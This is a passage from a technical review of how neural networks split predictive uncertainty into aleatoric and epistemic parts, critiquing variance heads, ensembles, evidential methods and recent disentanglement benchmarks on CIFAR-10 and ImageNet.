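Regression has no ceiling, because a variance can be as large as it likes, but a variance head mixes the two uncertainties in another way. Take all the examples that look alike to the network, with mean prediction μ and predicted variance v. Their average loss is lowest when v equals S, the mean squared residual (the average of (y − μ)² over the labels y), because the slope with respect to v, 1/(2v) − S/(2v²), is zero there. Now write each label as the true value f plus noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Expanding the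 square gives

S = σ² + (f − μ)²

because the cross term averages out to zero. The head learns the noise plus the squared bias.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 squared pixel and all five members of an ensemble place a pedestrian's left edge 2 pixels too far to the left. Each variance head learns a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The members agree on the position, so the decomposition gives 5 for aleatoric and 0 for epistemic uncertainty. The total is right, since the expected squared error is 5. But four fifths of that error comes from the model, and an engineer who trusted the split might buy a better camera instead of improving the network.

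The split can also go wrong when the members disagree. If one places the edge 2 pixels to the left of the truth and another places it 2 pixels to the right, each head still learns 5, and the spread between the means adds 4. The total is 9 because both estimates include the disagreement, although the average prediction is exactly right and has an expected squared error of only 1.

Classifiers have the same problem. If every ensemble member lacks the resolution to tell distant pedestrians from signposts, they may all output a probability of 0.5. The entropy formula then gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty, even though a better network could remove it.

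The derivation assumes that errors on the training data resemble errors on new data, which is often untrue for large networks. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied networks that predict both a mean and a variance and have enough capacity to fit every training label. At one extreme, the mean passes through all the labels, the residuals vanish and the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. At the other, a slight penalty on the weights of the mean network produces a flat, uninformative mean, and the variance network treats all the remaining variation as noise. They trained many networks with different penalties and found a sharp boundary between the two outcomes when the penalties were weak. Only part of the range of settings allowed a good fit to both the mean and the noise. A training setting unrelated to the sensor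 can therefore greatly change the aleatoric estimate.

### Simulations with known noise

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) extends the bias argument beyond squared error. For a broad class of loss functions, including the usual ones for classification, the expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance. Standard epistemic estimates cover at most the variance. Bias can arise because a model cannot represent the true relation, but Jiménez and colleagues think this matters less for flexible networks. They emphasise the bias that limited data and regularisation (any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) can cause even in a network that could represent the truth.

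They tested this on a curve with known noise. Its left side oscillates quickly and has almost no noise, while its right side is smooth and noisy. A good decomposition would therefore attribute most of the uncertainty on the left to epistemic sources and most of it on the right to aleatoric ones. On the left, a deep ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the oscillations, treated the resulting error as noise, and gave a low epistemic estimate. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 points lowered the epistemic estimate further, even where the ensemble's curve was still wrong.

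An exact posterior would help with some of this. If the model can represent the true curve, the posterior keeps curves close to the truth until the data rule them out, and the disagreement between them would show up as epistemic uncertainty. If the model cannot represent the true curve, more data will make the posterior concentrate on the best wrong one, and its bias will still count as noise. (Whether bias ought to count as epistemic at all is a separate question of definition.)

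### The variance that ensembles leave out

Even the variance part of epistemic uncertainty has more than one source. A trained network depends on the sample of data it received and on random choices in training, such as its starting weights. If D stands for the dataset and γ for the random choices, the variance of the prediction splits into

total variance = average over D of (variance over γ) + variance over D of (average over γ)

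Jiménez and colleagues call the first term procedural uncertainty and the second data uncertainty. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their spread can capture only procedural uncertainty.

To measure both terms, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each. They compared the variance across these 200 networks, which they call the reference, with the epistemic estimates of several methods. The table gives averages over the test points for training sets of two sizes.

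| Method | What produces the spread | 100 points | 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | New datasets and new starting weights | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | New starting weights | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | A random 60% of the data for each member | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random units switched off | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | Draws from a simple distribution fitted to the weights | 0.079 | 0.009 |
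| Laplace approximation | Draws from a distribution around one solution | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A long sequence of sampled weights | 2.131 | 0.378 |

Deep ensembles, bootstrap ensembles and dropout all fall well below the reference. The bootstrap result is surprising because its members train on different data. Jiménez and colleagues explain that resampling cannot supply cases that the original dataset lacks. They also write that every method falls below the reference, but in their own figures variational inference exceeds it with 100 points, and the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo exceed it by a large factor at both sizes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is meant to approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. In this test it also overestimated the noise by far more than any other method, so the run is weak evidence of what an exact posterior would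 do.

They repeated the comparison on records of New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of trip duration as the target. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was about 0.0129, of which about 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave 0.0083, close to the procedural part alone.

An epistemic estimate can fall short of the reference without being wrong by Bayesian standards. The reference measures how much predictions would vary if someone collected the data again, whereas a posterior describes the uncertainty that remains given the existing dataset. But the comparison shows that the spread of a deep ensemble omits a source of error that more data would reduce, which most users expect an epistemic estimate to include.

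The taxi data also provide some evidence that the effect of bias can be small. The ensemble's aleatoric variance averaged 0.1222, only 0.0004 away from a benchmark that Jiménez and colleagues obtained by training on all the trips. The gap was larger where the model was less accurate. But the benchmark also came from networks with variance heads, so it would include any bias that remains after training on the full dataset.

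### Why hard examples stay badly fitted

The loss that trains a variance head can itself create bias. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced this to the gradient, the signal that tells the network how to change its mean prediction. For one example, the gradient is

(μ − y) / v

so a large predicted variance weakens the correction. Suppose a network is wrong by 1 pixel on an easy edge and by 10 pixels on a hard one, and its variance head has learned the matching squared errors, 1 and 100. The gradients then have sizes 1 and 0.1. Under an ordinary squared-error loss they would be 1 and 10. The network therefore corrects the easy example ten times as strongly as the hard one. As its error on the easy example shrinks, the predicted variance shrinks too, and the imbalance grows.

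Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a sine curve with very little noise. After ten million updates, the network still had not fitted part of the curve, and it predicted large noise there. With the squared-error loss, the same task took about 100,000 updates. They attribute the slow start to symmetry. Early in training, the network finds roughly the best straight line, and the errors above and below it cancel, so training does little to bend the line. Once one part of the curve begins to fit, that part receives more weight. The unfitted region eventually received about a hundredth of the weight it would have had under equal weighting.

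Kendall and Gal saw the same weighting as an advantage because it lets a network ignore mislabelled or very noisy examples. Both views can be right, since the loss does not separate noisy examples from ones the network has not learned yet. In a simulated task where an agent moves an object along a line, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected examples were the most important ones because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

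Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by v^β and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, while β = 1 gives the mean the same gradients as squared error. They recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point, which would give the two edges above equal gradients. On a simulated robot pick-and-place task, this value reduced the prediction error by 41%. For depth estimation on NYUv2, the error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379, and the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted distributions fit the data, worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. The case for the remedy is therefore weaker in perception than in robotics.

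This problem comes from training rather than from the loss formula. The true mean minimises the original loss, so a perfect optimiser with enough data and capacity would find it. Exact inference would also avoid the problem because it does not follow gradients. Even with the remedy, however, the variance head still learns any remaining bias as noise, as Jiménez and colleagues point out.

### Networks that output a belief directly

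*Evidential deep learning* avoids repeated runs by training a single network to output a distribution over class probabilities. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which describes both the average probability of each class and how much those probabilities could vary. The spread is supposed to supply the epistemic estimate. *Deep Evidential Regression* applies the same idea to continuous quantities.

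The difficulty is that training data contain labels and not correct beliefs. A variance head can learn from squared residuals, but one label "pedestrian" doesn't indicate how certain anyone should be about a probability. (Several labels for the same image would carry more information.) The two obvious ways to score a belief against single labels both fail:

- If the loss scores only the average probability, it cannot tell a uniform belief over θ from a belief concentrated at 0.5. Both have the same average, so they receive the same loss.
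- If the loss averages the score over the whole belief, it penalises any spread. When half the labels are "pedestrian", a uniform belief has an expected loss of 1.44 bits and a belief concentrated at 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore drives the spread to zero, even if there are few examples.

A common solution is to add a penalty that pulls the belief back towards uniform. For two classes with evenly split labels, if the penalty for each example is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the usual measure of distance between distributions), the loss is lowest at exactly the belief that Bayes' rule would produce after 1/λ labels. With λ = 0.1, that is the belief after ten labels, with an epistemic estimate of 0.06 bits. Because λ sets this estimate, it is the same whether the training set contains ten such examples or a million, whereas an exact posterior after a million labels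 would have an epistemic estimate of almost zero.

Jiménez and colleagues report that published analyses, including one by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman from 2022, similarly conclude that regularisation tightly controls the epistemic estimates of evidential methods, and that these estimates are therefore meaningful only relative to one another. In a simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the average epistemic variance of Deep Evidential Regression rose from 0.003 with 100 training points to 0.013 with 500, although more data should have lowered it. The method's aleatoric estimates were also poor at every sample size they tried.

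A relative estimate can still be useful, since a system that flags unusual images only needs to rank them correctly. But that ranking depends on how the network extrapolates to unfamiliar images, which the loss on the training labels does not determine. An exact posterior would avoid this problem because it accounts for how many examples support each conclusion.

### Epistemic collapse in large networks

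Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Fellaji and Pennerath report that the epistemic estimate of a Bayesian neural network can collapse as the model grows. One might expect the opposite, because a larger network can represent more functions that fit the same training data, and these could disagree more on unfamiliar images. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) call this *epistemic collapse* in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*. The ensemble members make nearly the same predictions and mutual information shrinks towards zero, so total uncertainty becomes almost identical to the aleatoric estimate.

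Averaging is one possible explanation. If a large network behaves like the average of k smaller predictors with independent errors, the variance between large networks is 1/k of the variance between the small predictors. For example, if the small predictors have a variance of 16 squared pixels, the large networks would have a variance of 4 squared pixels when k is 4 and 1 when k is 16. Averaging does not remove errors that all the small predictors share, so the large networks would make similar but wrong predictions on unfamiliar objects. Their variance heads or class probabilities could capture only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

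Collapse does not affect the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images if it shrinks every epistemic estimate by the same factor. It does harm when it shrinks the estimates more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, or when a system relies on total uncertainty, to which the epistemic part now adds almost nothing.

Under the averaging explanation, collapse is a fault of approximate inference. Separately trained networks agree because each has already averaged away the differences, not because the data have ruled out every alternative. An exact posterior would weight every alternative that fits the data by its probability, so it should not collapse as the network grows unless the prior itself favoured functions that agree. Nobody can check this directly, because the exact posterior of a large network cannot feasibly be computed.

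## Experiments that change one source of uncertainty at a time

A full test of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates has to vary both the noise and the amount of training data, one at a time.

### An early comparison on a curve and on faces

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) extended Kendall and Gal's method from dropout to other ways of producing several predictions. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks, DropConnect and Flipout. DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Flipout learns a bell-shaped distribution for each weight and draws new weights on each pass.

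The first task was to fit the curve x sin x, with added noise that grows almost in proportion to x. The networks trained on 1,000 points between 0 and 10, then made predictions between 10 and 15, where the noise grows to about 1.5 times its level at 10. In that range, the ensemble and Flipout predicted a constant noise level. A single network with a variance head predicted growing noise, but this may have been luck, because the training data do not determine how the noise continues beyond 10.

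Dropout and DropConnect also gave epistemic estimates that were too high inside the training range. The ensemble's epistemic estimates were low outside that range, and they increased only when Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori switched to the reweighted loss of Seitzer and colleagues, which was designed to improve the variance head.

The second task used FER+, a set of face photographs in which ten people labelled each face with one of eight emotions. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori examined the five test images with the most label disagreement. The aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the annotators' labels, while the epistemic ones varied widely between methods. Flipout gave an epistemic estimate of zero for all five images, even where its prediction was wrong.

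Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori attributed this to Flipout's ability to reduce variance, and advised against using Flipout to separate the two uncertainties. But Flipout is designed to reduce variance in the training signal, not in the predictions. A likelier cause is that they disabled the prior, the part of the loss that normally stops the weight distributions from becoming too narrow. Without it, a network can reduce its training loss by narrowing those distributions until every pass gives nearly the same prediction.

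A study of two tasks concluded that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty interact and that ensembles separate them best. But it did not vary the noise or the amount of training data in either task, so the results could not show which source of uncertainty each estimate tracked.

### Four conditions and one error score

De Jong and colleagues, whose group includes Valdenegro-Toro, ran the missing experiments and revised their paper in February 2026. They require a pair of estimates to meet four conditions:

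- The aleatoric estimate follows the true aleatoric uncertainty.
- The epistemic estimate follows the true epistemic uncertainty.
- The aleatoric estimate ignores changes in epistemic uncertainty.
- The epistemic estimate ignores changes in aleatoric uncertainty.

The first two conditions are called consistency and the last two orthogonality. A measure of total uncertainty alone would meet the first two. The last two apply only when the true uncertainties vary independently, so the experiments change one uncertainty at a time.

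De Jong and colleagues changed epistemic uncertainty by training networks on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a dataset, keeping the classes balanced. They changed aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10 percentage points. They used classification error as a proxy for the true uncertainties and measured how closely each estimate correlated with it. They tested the same four methods on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. The image networks were small, with three convolutional layers.

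Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error combines the four correlations:

error = ¼ (|ρ(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |ρ(epistemic, data) − 1| + |ρ(aleatoric, data)| + |ρ(epistemic, noise)|)

Here ρ is the correlation between an estimate and the classification error, and "noise" or "data" indicates which experiment it comes from. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. If both estimates were the total uncertainty and followed the classification error perfectly, the four terms would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, giving a score of 0.5. If neither estimate responded to anything, the terms would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, again giving 0.5. A pair that scores near 0.5 therefore does no better than estimates that don't separate the two uncertainties at all.

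### More data raised the aleatoric estimate

The table gives the correlations for CIFAR-10 with the entropy decomposition. A positive value means the estimate rises as the network makes more errors.

| Method | Aleatoric, noise (ideal 1) | Epistemic, data (ideal 1) | Aleatoric, data (ideal 0) | Epistemic, noise (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.93 | 0.99 | −0.88 | 0.27 |
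| DropConnect | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.73 | 0.49 |
| Flipout | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.90 | 0.31 |

The epistemic estimate works fairly well, falling as the networks get more data and changing only moderately when labels are shuffled. The worst failure is in the aleatoric estimate, which should not depend on the amount of data. The ensemble's value of −0.90 means that this estimate was lowest when the networks had few examples and made many errors, and rose as they got more data. De Jong and colleagues write that this happened with every method, although Flipout's value of 0.13 is an exception.

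Wimmer and colleagues had found the opposite in three of their four cases, where the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through smaller training sets, with 100 times as many passes through 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) as through all 50,000 images. A network that trains for so long on so few images can memorise them and then make confident mistakes on new ones, which would give a low aleatoric estimate.

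Another experiment used a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points and trained networks for a fixed number of passes over the training data. Networks trained on little data underfitted and gave higher aleatoric estimates. Changing the training schedule could therefore make the aleatoric estimate rise or fall with more data, even though the noise in the data stays the same.

The scores reported by De Jong and colleagues don't support their conclusion that deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition are the best combination. Averaged over the four datasets, Flipout had an error of 0.363 and ensembles 0.434. On the two image datasets, dropout had the lowest error (0.295 and 0.294), while the ensemble had the highest on CIFAR-10 (0.415). Flipout's low average isn't a strong reason to choose it, because its aleatoric estimate responded weakly to shuffled labels on CIFAR-10 and had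 a correlation of −0.95 with the amount of data on Fashion-MNIST.

The score also depends on each method's settings. In another test on CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues varied the dropout rate of a larger network, ResNet-18, from 0.1 to 0.9. The error was lowest at a rate of 0.6, but accuracy began to fall above 0.5.

### Why Gaussian logits did worse

Average errors ranged from 0.507 to 0.729 with the Gaussian-logit decomposition and from 0.363 to 0.460 with the entropy decomposition. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both correlated almost perfectly with label noise (0.97 and 0.996, respectively), but the epistemic estimate barely correlated with the amount of training data (0.11).

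The formulas suggest this happens because the method computes both of its uncertainty figures from the same average class scores. Suppose every ensemble member gives "pedestrian" and "signpost" the same score. The members agree, so the epistemic variance is zero. But the equal scores convert to probabilities of 0.5 each, which have an entropy of 1 bit, and the method reports that bit as epistemic uncertainty. The entropy decomposition would correctly give zero epistemic uncertainty.

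Shuffled labels push the average scores closer together, which raises both figures. Using the epistemic variance directly, as Kendall and Gal did for segmentation, would avoid this problem.

### The ImageNet result

De Jong and colleagues also applied their test to ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an ensemble of three ResNeXt-50 networks from random starting weights and used the entropy decomposition. The four terms of the error were:

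| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate fails to follow noise | 0.001 |
| Epistemic estimate fails to follow data | 0.026 |
| Aleatoric estimate follows data | 0.947 |
| Epistemic estimate follows noise | 0.015 |

The four terms add up to 0.989, an average of about 0.25. Nearly all of the error comes from the 0.947 term, because the aleatoric estimate changes with the amount of training data as well as with the noise. That term is an absolute value, so it does not show whether the estimate rose or fell with more data. The epistemic estimate meets both of its conditions. In this experiment, then, a rise in the epistemic estimate would indicate a lack of knowledge, but a rise in the aleatoric estimate could come from noise or from a lack of knowledge.

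The choice of formula also affected how much noise leaked into the epistemic estimate. De Jong and colleagues tried replacing mutual information with either the variance of the members' probabilities or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of members. Leakage was 0.635 for the variance and 0.687 for the divergence, compared with 0.015 for mutual information.

A theorem in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* helps to explain the advantage over variance. For an exact posterior, a model that can represent the truth and a large training set, it gives

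mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (variance of pₖ) / pₖ

measured in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. Take the simplest case, a single kind of image with two possible labels and n training examples. The variance of the estimated probability p is about p(1 − p)/n, so it grows as the labels become more random. Dividing by the probabilities cancels this effect:

½ × [(1 − p)/n + p/n] = 1/(2n)

The result depends on the amount of data and not on the noise, as an epistemic estimate should. This can only be part of the explanation, because the same cancellation occurs in the pairwise divergence at this level of approximation, yet the pairwise divergence leaked the most.

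To save computation, de Jong and colleagues also used only four dataset sizes and four noise levels on ImageNet, with one run of each. With four points from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a leakage of 0.015 is weaker evidence than it looks. On CIFAR-10, they found that four steps gave an error within 0.05 of the error from ten, but this check covers only the average of the four terms.

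Correlation also doesn't capture the size or shape of a change. If accuracy falls in equal steps while an estimate takes the values 1, 3, 3 and 1, the correlation is zero, even though the estimate tripled. If the estimate takes the values 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the correlation is perfect, even though an engineer could ignore so small a change. The correlation of 0.947 therefore shows that the aleatoric estimate varies with the amount of training data, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter.

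### Ensembles that share pretrained weights

Engineers often start with a vision network pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on their own task, which takes less data and computation than training from scratch. To test how this affects uncertainty, de Jong and colleagues took one ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies of it on CIFAR-10. The error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch.

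The fine-tuned ensemble's epistemic estimates were very small. Both its epistemic and aleatoric estimates correlated almost as strongly with the wrong source of uncertainty as with the right one, with leakage correlations of 0.985 and 0.904. (De Jong and colleagues assign these figures differently in their text and their table.) The aleatoric estimate fell as the networks got more training data, whereas it had risen in the ensemble trained from scratch.

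This is probably because networks with the same starting weights remain too similar for their disagreement to capture epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that an ensemble's disagreement mainly reflects the randomness of training. On CIFAR-10, resampling the training data contributed about a fifth as much mutual information as changing the random seeds; on ImageNet, it contributed half as much. Sharing the starting weights removes much of this randomness. If the members then make the same mistakes, the entropy formula counts their uncertainty as aleatoric.

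Measurements of ensemble members support this account. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) trained 16 members on images of skin lesions and found that the members of an ordinary ensemble stayed close to their initial weights. Members made by training a separate small add-on to the network gave more varied predictions. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) notes that repeatedly fine-tuning a language model with different random seeds also tends to produce similar models.

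The size of the pretraining effect is uncertain. Pretraining was not the only difference between the ensembles, because the one trained from scratch appears to have had ten small networks, while the fine-tuned one had three larger ones. De Jong and colleagues also report an error of 0.415 instead of 0.332 for the CIFAR-10 ensemble in their main comparison, which would reduce the gap from 0.213 to 0.130.

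Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, independently found an effect of pretraining. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. For each noise level, they divided the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means the label noise did not raise the epistemic estimate, and they treat anything above 0.3 as substantial leakage.

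Their main networks used a low-rank weight distribution, which lets the weights vary in only a limited number of directions. The ratio stayed below 0.05 when they trained these networks from scratch, but rose to between 0.74 and 1.97 when they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a low-rank final layer on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the training regime caused the difference.

Their other results show that pretrained features do not always produce a high ratio and that the type of final layer matters too. On the same fixed network, a final layer without the low-rank restriction had a ratio of 0.33 with 10% noise and only 0.03 with 50% noise.

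The ratio can also be misleading. Between no noise and 50% noise, the mutual information of the unrestricted layer rose 85%, from 0.039 to 0.072 nats. Its ratio was low only because the aleatoric estimate started very small and grew more than thirtyfold. The mutual information of the low-rank layer rose by a similar absolute amount, from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats. Label noise could therefore set off an alarm with a fixed epistemic threshold with either layer, though one looks far better than the other when judged by the ratio.

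Toure and Stephens did not vary the amount of training data in this experiment, so their low ratios for networks trained from scratch support only one half of orthogonality, that noise does not affect the epistemic estimate. They did not test the other half, that a lack of knowledge does not affect the aleatoric estimate. De Jong and colleagues found the larger failure in that half.

### Other tests of dataset size

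Several other papers support the prediction that epistemic estimates fall with more data. In *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025), the average epistemic estimate for reconstructed CT scans fell as the training set grew. *JUCAL* (2026), which adjusts the aleatoric and epistemic parts of an ensemble's predictions together, reports that epistemic estimates fell on all six of its classification datasets with one version of the method and on five with another.

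*JUCAL* found no systematic decrease in the aleatoric estimate with more data and interprets this as agreement with theory. But an estimate that rises with more data, like the one in the CIFAR-10 ensemble, would also pass that test. An experiment has to rule out both increases and decreases to show that an estimate does not depend on the amount of data.

In wind-power forecasting, *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026) found that the aleatoric estimate became fairly stable only once ensembles had about 30% of the training set and another Bayesian method had about 50%. This suggests that leakage may matter most for small training sets. However, the ImageNet correlation of 0.947 came from networks trained on at least 25% of a very large dataset.

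Epistemic estimates do not always fall as the dataset grows. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), the epistemic estimates of simple networks on CIFAR-10 neither rose nor fell steadily with dataset size. Large networks with little data gave low estimates, as in epistemic collapse. In *BatchEnsemble* (2020), the predictions of dropout networks were equally diverse with 20%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. De Jong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 for dropout on the same images, so the result seems to depend on the network, its training and the measure of disagreement.

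Researchers still assume that the aleatoric estimate stays constant when the amount of training data changes. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, halves the training data and attributes the resulting differences in uncertainty mainly to the epistemic part. Halving the data should not change the true noise, but the controlled experiments show that it may change a network's estimate of that noise.

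### Removing a class

In a third experiment, de Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and used each estimate to pick out images of that class. They expected an AUROC near 0.5 for the aleatoric estimate and a higher one for the epistemic estimate. With deep ensembles and the entropy decomposition, the two AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.689 and 0.701 on CIFAR-10 and 0.780 and 0.787 on Fashion-MNIST. With dropout, the aleatoric estimate had the higher average AUROC over the four datasets (0.717 against 0.649).

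One suggested explanation is that the networks map familiar and unfamiliar images to the same internal features. The decomposition may therefore not be at fault, and the error score excludes this experiment. Whatever the cause, a robot could not rely on these estimates to choose between asking for help and taking another picture.

### Shuffled labels and real cameras

Label shuffling is a clean manipulation because it leaves the images unchanged, but this also makes it different from occlusion or sensor noise. A photograph of a half-hidden pedestrian is visibly ambiguous, whereas a photograph with a shuffled label looks like any other. Shuffling also affects all images equally, on average, so a network could pass the test by raising its aleatoric estimate by the same amount for every image, even if it could not distinguish a half-hidden pedestrian from a fully visible one.

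All the correlations use averages over whole test sets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not guarantee separation for individual images. They also use accuracy as a substitute for the true uncertainty and assume that each estimate should change linearly with accuracy, so an estimate that followed the true uncertainty along a curve would score lower.

They considered more realistic manipulations, such as blurring the training images, but rejected them for this purpose. Blur might make the labels less predictable, which would add aleatoric uncertainty, or it might only make the relation between image and label harder to learn, which would add epistemic uncertainty. The experimenter could not tell how much of each the blur had added.

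Few realistic datasets have known aleatoric uncertainty. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses five groups of datasets but identifies only two of the realistic ones as having it. One comes from computer simulations of materials under strain, and the other contains photographs of faces with several labels each.

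## The ImageNet benchmark and what correlated estimates prove

The controlled experiments measured averages over whole test sets, but a robot has to respond to one image at a time, so it needs aleatoric and epistemic estimates that rank individual images differently. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet and found that the two estimates ranked images in nearly the same order. De Jong and colleagues don't dispute the figures but argue that such a correlation proves nothing about whether the estimates are entangled.

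### Nineteen methods

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods. Twelve produce a distribution over class probabilities, from which one can compute separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. These include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, two evidential networks and the *shallow ensemble*, in which several output layers share one network. The other seven score an image without such a distribution, and include an ordinary classifier that serves as the baseline.

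The ImageNet experiments started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained each method for 50 more passes through the data, with five random seeds. They covered eighteen of the nineteen methods, because one needed too much memory and was unstable. The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks trained from scratch and covered all nineteen.

With the entropy decomposition, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. (The conference version of the paper gives 0.88 instead of 0.93.)

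Other formulas did little to separate the two estimates. The estimates remained highly correlated when Mucsányi and colleagues replaced mutual information with the variance of the predicted probabilities, and they also remained correlated under the *Bregman decomposition*, which splits a model's expected loss instead of its entropy. Adding corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, lowered the correlations only slightly on ImageNet.

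One likely cause is that both estimates come from the same raw class scores, as Mucsányi and colleagues suggest. Suppose two ensemble members have to choose between two classes, and the members' scores always differ by one unit. The table gives the resulting estimates in bits for an easy image and a hard one.

| Lead of the first class in raw score | Probabilities | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
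| 5 and 4 | 0.993 and 0.982 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 and 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.041 |

The members' scores differ by the same amount in both rows, but the epistemic estimate is about twenty times as high in the second. When one class is far ahead, changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities, so disagreement between the members barely shows in confident predictions. If the gap between the probabilities were fixed instead, mutual information would be higher for the confident pair. Many ImageNet photographs are easy, and for these both estimates will be close to zero whatever the source of the remaining uncertainty.

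### Each estimate on the other's task

High correlation would matter less if each estimate were still clearly better at the task it is meant for. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this with one task for each kind of uncertainty.

For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones. The corrupted half came from ImageNet-C, which applies effects such as blur and noise at five levels of severity. The benchmark used level two, which is mild but still reduced accuracy by 27%. For aleatoric uncertainty, the task was to match the disagreement among the several people who had labelled each image. The entropy of their labels served as the true aleatoric uncertainty.

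Most methods reached a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 on the human-label task. A perfect estimate could not reach 1 because annotators agreed completely on many images, so those images all tie at zero entropy. Nobody knows the highest achievable value. Methods differed much more on the corruption task.

These comparisons used each method's best formula for the task, chosen from as many as fourteen. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two parts of the entropy decomposition with each other, the aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images. The epistemic estimate also did notably well at matching human disagreement, although it is not supposed to reflect ambiguity.

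The shallow ensemble was the best of the twelve methods at detecting corruption when it used its best formula, but it did no better than the ordinary classifier when it used the epistemic estimate from the entropy decomposition.

Neither result proves entanglement on its own. Corruption also removes information from an image, so a correct aleatoric estimate may rise too. However, Mucsányi and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that human labels remain valid at severity two. If so, the corruption adds little ambiguity for people, though it may add more for a network that receives a smaller image. The epistemic estimate's success on ambiguous images might also be legitimate if networks have learned less about those images, and this possibility is central to the dispute.

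### Hard images may also be rare

Suppose most training photographs show one clear object, and few show a cluttered desk that could be labelled in several ways. Correct estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would both be high for the desk, the first because its label is ambiguous and the second because the network has seen few scenes like it. Both would be low for the clear photographs, so the estimates would correlate without any entanglement.

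De Jong and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Let A and E be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, and let a and e be estimates that each follow only their own target, apart from random error:

a = αA + error, e = βE + error

Here α and β are positive constants. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to A and E, then

covariance(a, e) = αβ × covariance(A, E)

so the estimates must correlate whenever the true uncertainties do. A pair in which both estimates simply report total uncertainty would correlate as well. Correlation therefore cannot tell a perfect pair from a useless one.

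The proof is valid, but it doesn't support de Jong and colleagues' further claim that a high correlation on complex datasets is "a sign of a well-calibrated model", because the useless pair has a high correlation too.

The same assumptions also limit how far the objection can go. Random error can only weaken a correlation, so separated estimates cannot correlate more strongly than the true uncertainties. For example, if A and E correlate at 0.45, and each estimate correlates at 0.8 with its own target, then the estimates should correlate at

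0.8 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.29

This formula is exact for ordinary correlation but only approximate for rank correlation. An observed correlation of 0.99 would require the true uncertainties to be almost perfectly correlated, or the two estimates to share their errors. The dispute is therefore about how strongly ambiguity and lack of knowledge really correlate on ImageNet.

### Does 0.45 answer the objection?

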